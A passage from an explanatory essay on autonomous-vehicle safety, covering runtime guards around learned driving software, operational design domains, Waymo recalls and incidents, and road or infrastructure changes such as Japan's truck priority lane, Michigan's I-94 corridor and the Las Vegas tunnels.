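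An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. One human driver misjudging a junction doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so that day, but a software update can put the same mistake into every car in a fleet overnight. Crash counts leave out some harm as well. According to the City of San Francisco, robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews dozens of times.

Airlines partly address this problem by investigating every incident and repairing the cause across the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model showing that this practice makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. They also accept starting with a few vehicles for a year and using their record to support a larger fleet the next year. But they require strong confidence in the design before the first vehicle carries anyone, and they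 don't think anyone can have that confidence in a learned driver.

### Simple guards around learned parts

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and look to a guard for the missing confidence. The guard is a separate component that checks what the learned components do and intervenes if necessary. If it is conventional software, engineers can examine it completely. The unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace is easy to guard, because the guard only has to track the aircraft's position.

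*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers automatic emergency braking in a car. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and the guard brakes if that distance falls below the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 15 metres. The calculation is nearly the same as for a train.

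On a railway, though, anything on the track is a reason to stop. On a street, the object 15 metres ahead may be an empty cardboard box, or a car parked on the outside of an upcoming bend. Each false alarm makes the car brake hard and risks a collision from behind. The guard also does nothing about a car approaching from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby mention American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

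People tend to switch off a guard that intervenes too often. Uber had disabled the factory-installed emergency braking on its car in Tempe so that it wouldn't conflict with the software under test. Uber had also restricted emergency braking in its own software because of false alarms. Emergency braking therefore depended on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone.

A more sophisticated guard would check each planned movement against a description of the surroundings, including the position and speed of everyone nearby. Engineers can write and verify the physics needed for this check. But the description comes from learned perception, so any errors in it carry over to the guard. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the guard will apply the physics correctly and still calculate that the road is clear. A guard of this kind in the Cruise car, using the same description, would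 have had no better information about the woman than the software it was supposed to check.

Designers can give the guard its own sensors and a network trained on different images. If each network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But some scenes are hard for any network, such as a person in dark clothes lying on wet asphalt. If one encounter in 100,000 is like that and both networks fail in it, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100,000, a thousand times the rate calculated for independent failures. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that such failures are independent. The three antennas at Munich agreed for a similar reason.

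One proposal is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A second learned system with a simpler picture of the road would sit between the main driver and the emergency brake. The main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the middle layer, which detects only an unknown object, changes lanes in good time. In the safety case, the middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The simple brake still has to provide the safety, so it would have to cover every serious hazard, including those from the side.

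In San Francisco, a simple rule that the car stays where it is after any impact until a person releases it could have prevented the dragging. To follow this rule, the car would need to detect impacts but not to perceive the street. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff, who in this case were connected within five seconds. Under the stricter rule, the car would block a lane after every minor bump, and there would be some danger if it had stopped on a tram line. The first impact was much harder to prevent. A radar-triggered brake would have had to respond at the moment the woman landed in the lane. To brake earlier, the car would have had to recognize that a person in the next lane was in trouble.

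## Limiting where a learned driving system may operate

Developers who can't show that a learned driving system is safe on every road can start with the roads and weather for which they have the best evidence. Those conditions make up the system's operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International added the term in 2016 to J3016, its standard defining the levels of driving automation. A level 4 system does all the driving inside its ODD and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Waymo classifies its robotaxis as level 4.

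An operational design domain (ODD) sets operating conditions as well as geographic boundaries. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reports that Waymo's ODD covers places, types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic law. The paper also describes how Uber prepared a new area. Staff drove through it, tagged the recordings with details of the roads and the road users they had met, and built matching simulations and track tests. A company can repeat this work each time it extends its ODD, so that it has evidence for each extension.

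### Writing the domain down

Standards bodies have tried to give developers a common list of headings. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) dates the British PAS 1883 to August 2020 and the international ISO 34503 to August 2023. Both divide the domain into scenery (roads, junctions and structures), environmental conditions (weather, light and radio coverage) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The developer states under each heading what the system can handle. For the street shuttle from the first section, a short ODD might look like this:

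| Heading | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped two-lane streets, and junctions with traffic lights or stop signs | Motorways, tunnels, level crossings, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight or street lighting, rain up to 5 mm an hour, visibility of at least 150 m | Snow, ice, standing water |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, with the shuttle at 40 km/h or less | Emergency scenes, officers directing traffic by hand |

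An ODD only records the assumptions that the safety case depends on. Unlike a fence, it doesn't make them true, so nothing in this table keeps roadworks off the street.

The shuttle can easily respect limits on speed and motorway use, because it controls its own speed and its map reliably shows where the motorways are. Other limits are harder to respect, because rain, roadworks and police officers can appear on a street that was inside the operational design domain (ODD) an hour earlier.

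Even a numerical limit can be vague. If a weather station records 5 millimetres of rain in an hour, there may have been 50 dry minutes and 10 minutes of rain at 30 millimetres an hour, six times the shuttle's limit of 5 millimetres an hour. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that the vehicle has to monitor its own situation and abilities as it drives, because the boundaries of an operational design domain (ODD) are uncertain.

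### A motorway at 60 km/h

A well-chosen domain can remove much of what a driving system would otherwise have to handle, as UN Regulation 157 shows. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver stays in the seat but does something else. The original text took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The introduction, in the copy on the legal database Lexploria, restricts the system to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, opposing traffic is physically separated, and other traffic is prevented from cutting across.

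The distances in this table assume a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Limit in the first version | What the system no longer has to do | Later amendments |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians or cyclists | Predict whether people at the roadside will cross | Keep the limit |
| Barrier between directions, no crossing traffic | Judge gaps in oncoming traffic, give way at junctions | Keep the limit |
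| At most 60 km/h | React to anything more than about 36 m ahead | Allow 130 km/h, which needs about 148 m |
| No lane changes | Judge how fast cars are approaching from behind in the next lane | Allow lane changes |
| Passenger cars only | Control a loaded lorry or bus | Admit lorries and buses |

A system that is allowed to change lanes must again make a particularly hard judgement about traffic approaching from behind. Suppose the car is doing 110 km/h on a German motorway without a speed limit, and another car is approaching from behind in the next lane at 200 km/h. The gap closes by 25 metres every second. If the lane change takes five seconds, the system has to detect the other car when it is at least 125 metres behind, or further to give its driver time to brake.

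Even where pedestrians are banned, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view and to be able to stop when its lane is blocked. A driver whose car has broken down may well get out and walk. The road rules make such encounters rare, so the system needs less skill at predicting what pedestrians will do, but it must still detect them.

Mercedes-Benz received German approval for such a system in December 2021, for use in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. Drivers could use it in a jam but had to take over once traffic sped up. This restriction made the product less valuable, which gives manufacturers a reason to ask for a wider domain.

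### Noticing the way out

To stay within its ODD, a driverless fleet might work as follows.

1. Before a trip, the operator compares the route with the map, the weather forecast and known closures, and refuses the trip if any of it lies outside.
2. During the trip, the software checks the car's position and speed, and estimates rain and visibility from its own sensors.
3. It also looks for things that no simple sensor measures, such as cones, floodwater or an officer's hand signals.
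4. If the car is about to leave the ODD, the software slows down, changes the route, hands over to a driver if there is one, or stops.

Under Regulation 157, the system signals the driver to take over and allows ten seconds before it starts stopping the car. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time. The system must therefore detect a problem well ahead, or keep driving safely for ten seconds in conditions it wasn't designed for.

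A car that detects fog only at the boundary may detect it too late. With the same braking as before, a car at 100 km/h needs about 91 metres to stop. If its sensors reach only 50 metres in the fog, it can't stop within the distance it can see. It must slow to 72 km/h before it enters, so it has to recognize the fog from outside.

In most older systems, a person kept the machine within its operating limits. Pilots, for instance, are supposed to avoid extreme weather, so engineers could limit their safety case to ordinary weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driverless vehicle has no such person and must enforce its own limits. It must refuse trips outside its operational design domain (ODD) and respond acceptably when a sudden event takes it outside that domain.

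They consider it harder to recognize that the car has left its ODD than to carry out the stop. If too few people in the training images wore yellow, a learned system might not recognize a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It might also mistake the yellow tape around an emergency scene for harmless plastic and drive through it. The car needs to understand such scenes well enough to stay out of them, even though the developer excluded them because the car couldn't handle them.

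Koopman and Widen would drop the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. Outside the operational design domain (ODD), they ask only for a reasonable response that reduces the risk, although their change, taken literally, would require an argument about every possible environment, which nobody could finish. They also let a developer make a human operator responsible for enforcing the ODD where appropriate.

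Stopping, the obvious response, can also cause harm. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis that stop when in doubt have obstructed fire crews. An operating limit can also trap a car. In April 2024, a Waymo car on its way to the depot in San Francisco pulled over in a coned-off area beside a freeway ramp. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that the only other way out was the freeway, where Waymo at the time drove only with a human at the wheel. Other vehicles followed the first car into the closure, and six Waymos got stuck and caused a traffic jam because the software kept them within the ODD.

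### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A car occasionally sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars had crowded the junction outside his flat. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also hit mobile phone networks.

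Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and 40 assistants each need 30 seconds per request. The assistants can answer 80 requests a minute, so a queue forms if the cars send requests faster than that.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Cars waiting at any moment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | About 27 | 30 seconds |
| 9 minutes | About 280 | 3.5 minutes |

Doubling the rate of requests multiplies the number of stopped cars by ten. The same staff would have almost nothing to do in ordinary conditions, when dark traffic signals are rare.

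Waymo had described its domain correctly: it included dark signals, and the cars could mostly deal with them. But the process for confirming the cars' choices depended on an assumption about the environment, that few cars would need help at once. The power cut made this assumption false because it affected every car at the same time. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had found them effective in smaller power cuts.

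Koopman and Widen had raised this possibility the year before, when they asked what an earthquake that cut power or communications would do. In 2023 a concert had reportedly overloaded the phone network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street that wasn't involved in the event. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stalled cars in December were blocking each other. Staff who treat each car separately may not notice that one has to move before another can.

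Waymo paused the service and parked its cars. It then began sending them information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. With fewer requests for human review, the queues are shorter, but people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how they predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car on to clear the road.

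Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December.

Waymo's cars handled school buses badly inside a domain that had not changed and had been described correctly. School buses are an ordinary part of the streets Waymo had chosen. As with the Yokohama train, the danger came from a combination, here an old feature of the streets and a new prediction method.

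The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, states that an assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car had been right to stop, but after this answer it passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers on that street did no better.

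In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Reuters reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) that most of the violations happened after Waymo had said the remedy was complete.

Austin's school district had instead asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could guarantee lawful driving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Software could enforce this narrower domain with only a map and a clock. But school buses also pick up children along ordinary roads, so a limit drawn around schools would miss many of the stops.

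### Onto the freeway

Bloomfield and Rushby call freeways easier than city streets, and Regulation 157 covered them first. Waymo started with city streets and did not offer freeway rides until late 2025. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had expanded to 11 American markets by May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

Roadworks were the main difficulty. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo had counted 13 cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It returned to freeways in July with new software, first in Phoenix, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The later dates below come from that account,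 The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the next recall filing.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Freeway service starts again in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions in which its cars may use freeways. A car in San Francisco tries to get past police cars that are holding back traffic |
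| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed lane marked with cones |
| 10 and 11 November | Waymo adds further restrictions |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways |

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in other states as well. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn cases, but so few cases are weak evidence of safety. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision risk as high as 24 per cent per entry.

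Roadworks temporarily remove the constraints that make a freeway easy to drive, and there may be workers on foot behind a row of cones. The car therefore has to detect that it has left its operating domain. Freedom Bunker quotes the June filing, which attributes the entries into construction zones to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. In the first case, the software failed to detect that the car had left the domain. In the second, it may have recognized the construction zone and still selected the wrong maneuver.

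The narrower limits of 6 November didn't keep the three cars out on 9 November. A rule to avoid closed lanes works only if the company knows which lanes are closed or the car can recognize them. The DMV's ban is much cruder, but a car needs only a map to follow it.

Flooding led Waymo to restrict its operating domain in a similar way. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a limit of 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), slowed down and drove in, because its software didn't treat the water as a reason to stop. Waymo excluded further combinations of place and weather the same day, as it reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The earlier domain was too broad because it included fast roads that might flood, and the cars couldn't yet handle flooding on them safely. A month later, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and three Texas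 cities because of extreme weather, according to SFist (2026).

### What evidence came with each step

Under California rules of April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it may carry passengers without a driver (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the calculation used earlier for Cruise, 50,000 miles without an injury rule out only rates above about one injury per 17,000 miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers 50,000 miles in about four hours. Such a test can expose gross faults, but it can't show that a car is safer than a human driver.

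Waymo's crash record is far stronger evidence about safety on city streets than on freeways, because the 57 million miles it covers ended in January 2025, before the company offered freeway rides to the public. The record also counts only crashes, so if a car drives through a work zone without hitting anyone, those miles count as safe.

The airport service shows how one extension of the operating domain can depend on another. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, SFist reported that riders couldn't take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport that weekend, at least not by freeway. A terminal also has crowded kerbs and drivers who stop wherever they find a gap, so good results on the road to the airport wouldn't show how the cars behave at the terminal.

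Driving in winter weather would require new evidence, because miles driven in Phoenix and Los Angeles, however many, don't include these conditions. Snow hides lane markings, clings to sensors and can multiply the braking distance.

In late 2025 the California DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area, whose southern part had mostly ended at the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A system's existing driving record applies best to a new area when that area is nearby and has similar streets.

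### Smaller domains with simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby propose another use of domains. A single guard over the learned driver would brake too late in some conditions and too often in others, so they suggest putting several guards in the car, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD, and a detector that selects the right one.

In dense traffic, the guard could combine a forward radar with emergency braking. At 30 km/h, with a 0.2-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car stops in about 6 metres. Anything that close to the bumper is probably a good reason to brake. At 110 km/h the car needs about 65 metres, and within that distance the radar may pick up a sign or a vehicle on the far side of a bend. So for highways Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a guard that looks further ahead, using cameras and conventional image processing, and reduces speed instead of braking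 hard.

The developer would choose each micro-ODD to suit a guard that engineers can check. The domain's boundaries need not match any familiar type of road. The arrangement then depends on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task "seems to be rather simple", and that conventional software or a credibly trustworthy learned component might perform it.

That is plausible if the detector only has to tell slow traffic from an open highway, which it can mostly do from the car's speed and a map. It would be much less plausible if the highway guard were also designed on the assumption that nobody was on foot. The detector would then have to recognize roadworks, and Waymo's far more sophisticated software repeatedly failed to do that. Designers could use only boundaries that simple sensors can detect. They could also have the system switch to the most cautious guard whenever the detector's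 output is uncertain, though this would bring back some of the false alarms.

### Who draws the boundary

Approval rules differ in who decides on the domain and who examines it.

| Rule | Who sets the domain | What the authorities examine | Who responds at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The regulation, identically for every manufacturer | A type of car, against common requirements and tests | The driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops |
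| Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving | The operator proposes particular roads | A federal authority examines the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law examines the roads | The vehicle stops safely, and a human "technical supervisor" can clear it to continue |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorization names the locations and circumstances | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally there | A person in the car or a licensed operator, depending on the type of system |

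The UN approach is the easiest to check because every car of a given type is checked against the same list. It suits motorways, which are built to similar standards in many countries. Such a list would be hard to write for city streets, which differ too much from one another.

German officials examine the actual roads. They can ask about a particular level crossing or school entrance, much as they would in a hazard analysis, but they must repeat the work for every new area. British law leaves more room to define a domain by circumstances as well as places, which makes the developer's evidence more important.

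In all three, the authorities approve a description of the surroundings at one moment, but California has added ways to change it afterwards. The DMV's new rules let it restrict part of a company's operation, as it did with the freeways. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-entry zone, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Driverless cars inside the zone must leave, and no others may enter. The cars don't have to recognize a fire scene from flashing lights and tape, because they receive its outline as a set of coordinates. A car that reaches the fire before receiving the coordinates still has to recognize it.

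## Changing roads and public behaviour to suit automated vehicles

In California, a driverless car receives the outline of a fire scene as a no-entry zone, which saves it a hard perception task. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, proposed several similar measures in a 2016 essay in Wired. In the passage that Highways Magazine quotes, he suggests that construction workers carry wireless beacons instead of directing traffic by hand, that builders file their plans in advance, and that emergency vehicles signal their presence electronically. Ng thought that with such "modest changes" existing roads could safely carry both automated and human-driven cars. The commentator Brad Templeton writes in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* that the press made the essay sound more drastic than it was.

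### Ng and Brooks

Two years later, a reporter for The Verge asked Ng whether an automated car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many cars could if the person was on a crossing, but said that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He suggested that developers work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to solve the pogo stick problem. By then he ran a fund that had invested in Drive.AI, a self-driving start-up.

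Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He claimed not to believe that Ng had said this, and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". Companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. Brooks wrote that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could ask people not to drive drunk and save many of those lives at once, without automated cars.

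Ng defended himself in the Los Angeles Times (2018) by pointing out that people have always adapted to new kinds of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains, and drivers learned to expect children around a stopped school bus. His position also has a physical basis, since no software can stop a car in time for someone who jumps out two metres ahead. He did not want pedestrians to do all the adapting, however. Drive.AI painted its test cars bright orange and fitted them with screens that could show people that the car was waiting for them to cross.

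The railway example also supports Brooks's argument, however. As he points out, driverless trains depend on barriers, not on people's good sense. Asking pedestrians to change their behaviour constrains them much less. If 10,000 people cross a street each day and a campaign reduces the share who cross outside the marked crossings from 10 to 5 per cent, 500 still do, and the car has to detect every one of them. Brooks thought society was "more likely to geo fence self-driving cars than accept poor safety from them". Companies did roughly that when they confined their cars to operational design domains.

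Brooks also worried about how pedestrians would negotiate with automated cars. On a dark country road, he would climb into the bushes when a car came because he couldn't tell whether the driver had seen him. In a city, pedestrians and drivers negotiate by watching each other. If a car gives no sign that it has detected them, pedestrians may have to be as cautious on every street as he was on that country road. Some people, however, repeatedly stepped in front of Waymo's cars as a prank, confident that the cars would stop.

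Waymo's later record suggests that Ng's earlier proposals were better than his remark about pedestrians. Its cars injured pedestrians far less often than human drivers did, even though nobody had trained the public to behave differently around them. But the cars repeatedly failed at freeway roadworks, where beacons and a reliable register of closures would help.

### How pedestrians lost the roadway

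Ng's request has a precedent in American law. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became an offence in most of the United States only because car manufacturers lobbied hard for it in the early 1920s, largely to head off strict speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales. Cities restricted pedestrians when they could have made streets safer by limiting cars.

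Critics fear the same outcome with automated cars. A company gains if its cars can drive faster or with simpler software, while the people who lose access to the roadway are often not its customers. If the nearest crossing is 150 metres away, someone going to the shop opposite has to walk an extra 300 metres, which takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace and much longer with a walking frame.

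Jaywalking laws also never turned streets into closed environments. Uber's test car killed a woman in Tempe who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman who had started to cross against a red signal. The law may affect who is to blame, but the car still has to detect people who break it.

Supporters reply that teaching people how to behave around traffic protects them too. Maya Pindeus, whose London start-up models pedestrian behaviour, compares such teaching with the awareness campaigns that Germany and Austria ran in the 1960s. German pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Cars, speed limits and emergency medicine also changed greatly over those decades, so these figures don't measure how much the campaigns contributed.

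In *Driving in the Networked Age*, the investor Reid Hoffman proposes prohibiting human-driven cars in many places and expects the public eventually to demand it. People could still drive for pleasure on race tracks and very remote roads. Where the ban applied, automated cars would no longer have to predict what human drivers will do, but people who couldn't afford an automated car would lose access unless cheap shared ones were available.

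### A priority lane for trucks in Japan

On 3 March 2025, Japan began a trial of automated trucks on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway. The trucks had priority in one of the three lanes in each direction from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays. The Japan Times (2025) reports that ordinary vehicles could still use that lane and that the transport ministry only asked their drivers not to obstruct the test trucks. The trucks therefore still carried lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), cameras and a human driver.

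The roadside equipment helps most where a truck joins the expressway. A loaded truck accelerates slowly, and at the start of the slip road its own sensors can't detect the traffic it has to join. A car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in ten seconds, so a truck choosing its gap ten seconds ahead needs data on cars nearly 300 metres before the merge. Sensors beside the main carriageway measure the cars' speed and position, and, according to MLIT's research institute, a transmitter sends the data to the truck every tenth of a second. The truck can then time its acceleration to reach a gap.

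In 2026, MLIT reported on 74 merges with this help and 48 without. In 4 of the 48 unassisted merges, a following vehicle changed lanes to avoid the truck. In 20 of the 74 assisted merges, the truck used the data to adjust its timing and merged smoothly, and nobody had to avoid it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the ministry selected those 20 for having gone well, and 20 merges in a row without an avoidance would happen about 18 per cent of the time even if the data made no difference. The research institute gives an avoidance rate of 4 per cent for assisted merges, which is still lower than the rate for unassisted ones.

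Other results were more modest:

| Measure | What it was meant to spare the truck | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Priority lane | Slow or obstructive traffic | No marked change in how others drove. One truck at 80 km/h spent over a minute behind a vehicle doing less than 70 |
| Warnings of roadworks | Late lane changes | Trucks changed lanes in time when the message named the closed lane |
| Warnings of breakdowns and debris | Late lane changes | Messages gave the position but not the lane |

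The trucks completed hands-free runs from one service area to another, with no major fault in the driving system. Drivers took over in situations such as a vehicle parked on the acceleration lane, which the priority rule did not prevent. In July 2026, MLIT called for participants in a further trial, on the Tohoku Expressway, where the merging lanes are about 200 metres long instead of 500.

The ministry also tested smaller changes for automated buses on ordinary streets. Repainting a road is far cheaper than adding a lane, and it doesn't exclude other vehicles. At a junction in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, engineers moved a stop line back 6 metres to give turning buses more room, and narrowed a striped area that obstructed their lane changes. Together with new road markings, this halved driver takeovers there, from 0.22 to 0.11 per trip. After the engineers removed the striped area completely, the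 rate fell to 0.06.

### Interstate 94 in Michigan

Michigan's Department of Transportation (MDOT) and Cavnue, a road-technology company, plan to convert the left lane in each direction on 39.3 miles (63 kilometres) of Interstate 94 between Detroit and Ann Arbor. They started with a pilot on 3 miles (5 kilometres) of the westbound side. Flexible posts separate the lane from the next lane, and poles in the median carry radars, other sensors and radios. According to MDOT (2023), Cavnue funded the pilot, which also required a wider shoulder and underground conduit.

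At first the equipment did not reduce what vehicles had to do themselves. According to Axios' *First look* (2024), it sent data on traffic, potholes and obstacles to the road authority, and vehicles were to receive the data later. In June 2026 the state planned to demonstrate warnings of hazards and work zones to conference visitors along the route. The state's project page, *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*, lists the pilot's equipment and an expected end in December 2025, but no results for safety or traffic.

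The lane would initially be open to everyone. *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor* says the state might later reserve it for connected and automated vehicles, and might charge their drivers an optional fee. Planners rejected an additional lane because there wasn't enough room. Where the road has three lanes each way, reserving one would take a third of the road from other drivers. Planners of automated highways faced the same problem in the 1990s.

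China's "vehicle-road-cloud" pilots apply the same idea to city streets. Roadside sensors monitor junctions, a shared computing platform combines their data, and vehicles receive the result. As in Michigan, other traffic stays on the road, so the sensors help vehicles perceive their surroundings but do not make those surroundings simpler.

### The Las Vegas tunnels

Elon Musk's Boring Company has gone much further and built closed roads for cars. Its Teslas carry passengers through single-lane, one-way tunnels between the halls of the Las Vegas Convention Center and nearby hotels. Steve Hill, head of the tourism authority that commissioned the first tunnels, expects the tunnels to be much easier for an automated car than open streets because the company controls what enters (Mathews, 2025, *Tesla self-driving cars are being tested in Boring Co. tunnels*).

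Human drivers still operated the Vegas Loop's cars more than a year after tests of the self-driving software began. Vezess' *Különleges alagútrendszer húzódik Las Vegas alatt, videót készítettünk lent* (2026) reports from a January 2026 visit that every car had a driver steering by hand. The same month, X107.5's *Vegas Loop Launches Airport Drop-offs as Part of Underground Transit Expansion* (2026) reported that self-driving Teslas had run on some routes with a safety driver on board. According to Tesla Mag's November article *Vegas Loop* (2026), the company's reports on trade-show traffic omit the share of automated trips. Meanwhile, the robotaxi company Zoox was carrying passengers on the streets above. Herger (2026), in *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026*, describes a ride with no employee in the vehicle.

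Hill gave several reasons for keeping the drivers. Tests had begun at the end of 2024 with Tesla's standard software and no passengers, and the safety drivers periodically had to take over. The rock walls and coloured lights confused a system that relies on cameras alone. The authority wanted proof that the cars were safe, probably with advice from a consultant, and it wanted visitors to feel comfortable with driverless cars. Trespassers had also got into the tunnels.

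Closing a road makes a simpler controller possible, but the designers still have to install one. The company closed its road but kept a car whose perception developers had built for open roads, and the car had trouble with the coloured lighting. Those lights would make little difference to the laser steering of a Heathrow pod, and a block system could keep the cars apart without cameras.

The company has a reason to use ordinary cars. Trips to the airport begin in a tunnel and continue on public streets, where local rules allow up to 4 miles. According to an article in TransportXtra, the Heathrow pods would most probably fail on an open road. A driver can handle both parts of the trip, but a car automated only for the tunnel would need someone to take over at the exit.

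### When a separate road pays for itself

The first 1.7 miles (2.7 kilometres) of tunnel and three stations cost about $47 million, or about $17 million per kilometre, according to Fox LA's *Elon Musk’s Vegas Loop moves downtown with 1st city construction permit*. If the tunnel lasts 30 years, each kilometre costs about $1,570 a day, excluding interest and upkeep.

If cars that never leave the tunnels don't need the sensors and computers required on a street, and this equipment would last 400,000 kilometres, the savings would cover the cost of the tunnel once enough cars used it to save $1,570 per kilometre of tunnel per day. The equipment prices are also assumptions.

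| Street equipment for one car | Cost per kilometre driven | Cars a day at which the tunnel breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.5 cents | About 63,000 |
| $40,000 | 10 cents | About 16,000 |
| $100,000 | 25 cents | About 6,300 |

An ordinary lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, or 48,000 a day if it is always full, so at $10,000 the tunnel can never catch up. At $40,000 it needs about 16,000 cars a day, or one every five and a half seconds. During a four-day trade show in November 2026, the tunnels carried 127,566 passengers. At three passengers per car, that is about 10,600 car trips a day across a network with 14 stations, so even then the traffic in any one tunnel was below the 16,000 needed.

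The same $47 million would equip 1,175 cars at $40,000 each. The fleet had 130 cars in January 2026, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co.’s Vegas Loop’s future build detailed by company president*.

The tunnel would compare less well if the calculation included interest, or if the cars also drove on streets, where they need the equipment anyway. But the tunnel also adds road space under a crowded district, which equipment in a car can't do. A city that needs the extra road should count only part of the tunnel's cost as a cost of automation. If it counts a quarter, the break-even point at $40,000 falls to about 4,000 cars a day.

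Poles with sensors cost much less than tunnels, but they also save less. The trucks on the Shin-Tomei received roadside data but still carried their own lidar and cameras. If poles replace only a tenth of a vehicle's equipment, they need ten times as much traffic to pay for themselves as poles that replace all of it.

### Relying on equipment at the roadside

The ministry tested roadside sensors in five Japanese cities to help buses turn right at traffic lights. Japan drives on the left, so a bus turning right has to cross oncoming traffic, and a large vehicle waiting opposite can hide what is behind it. The person on board had to intervene on 63 of 435 trips without the sensors and on 22 of 558 trips with them.

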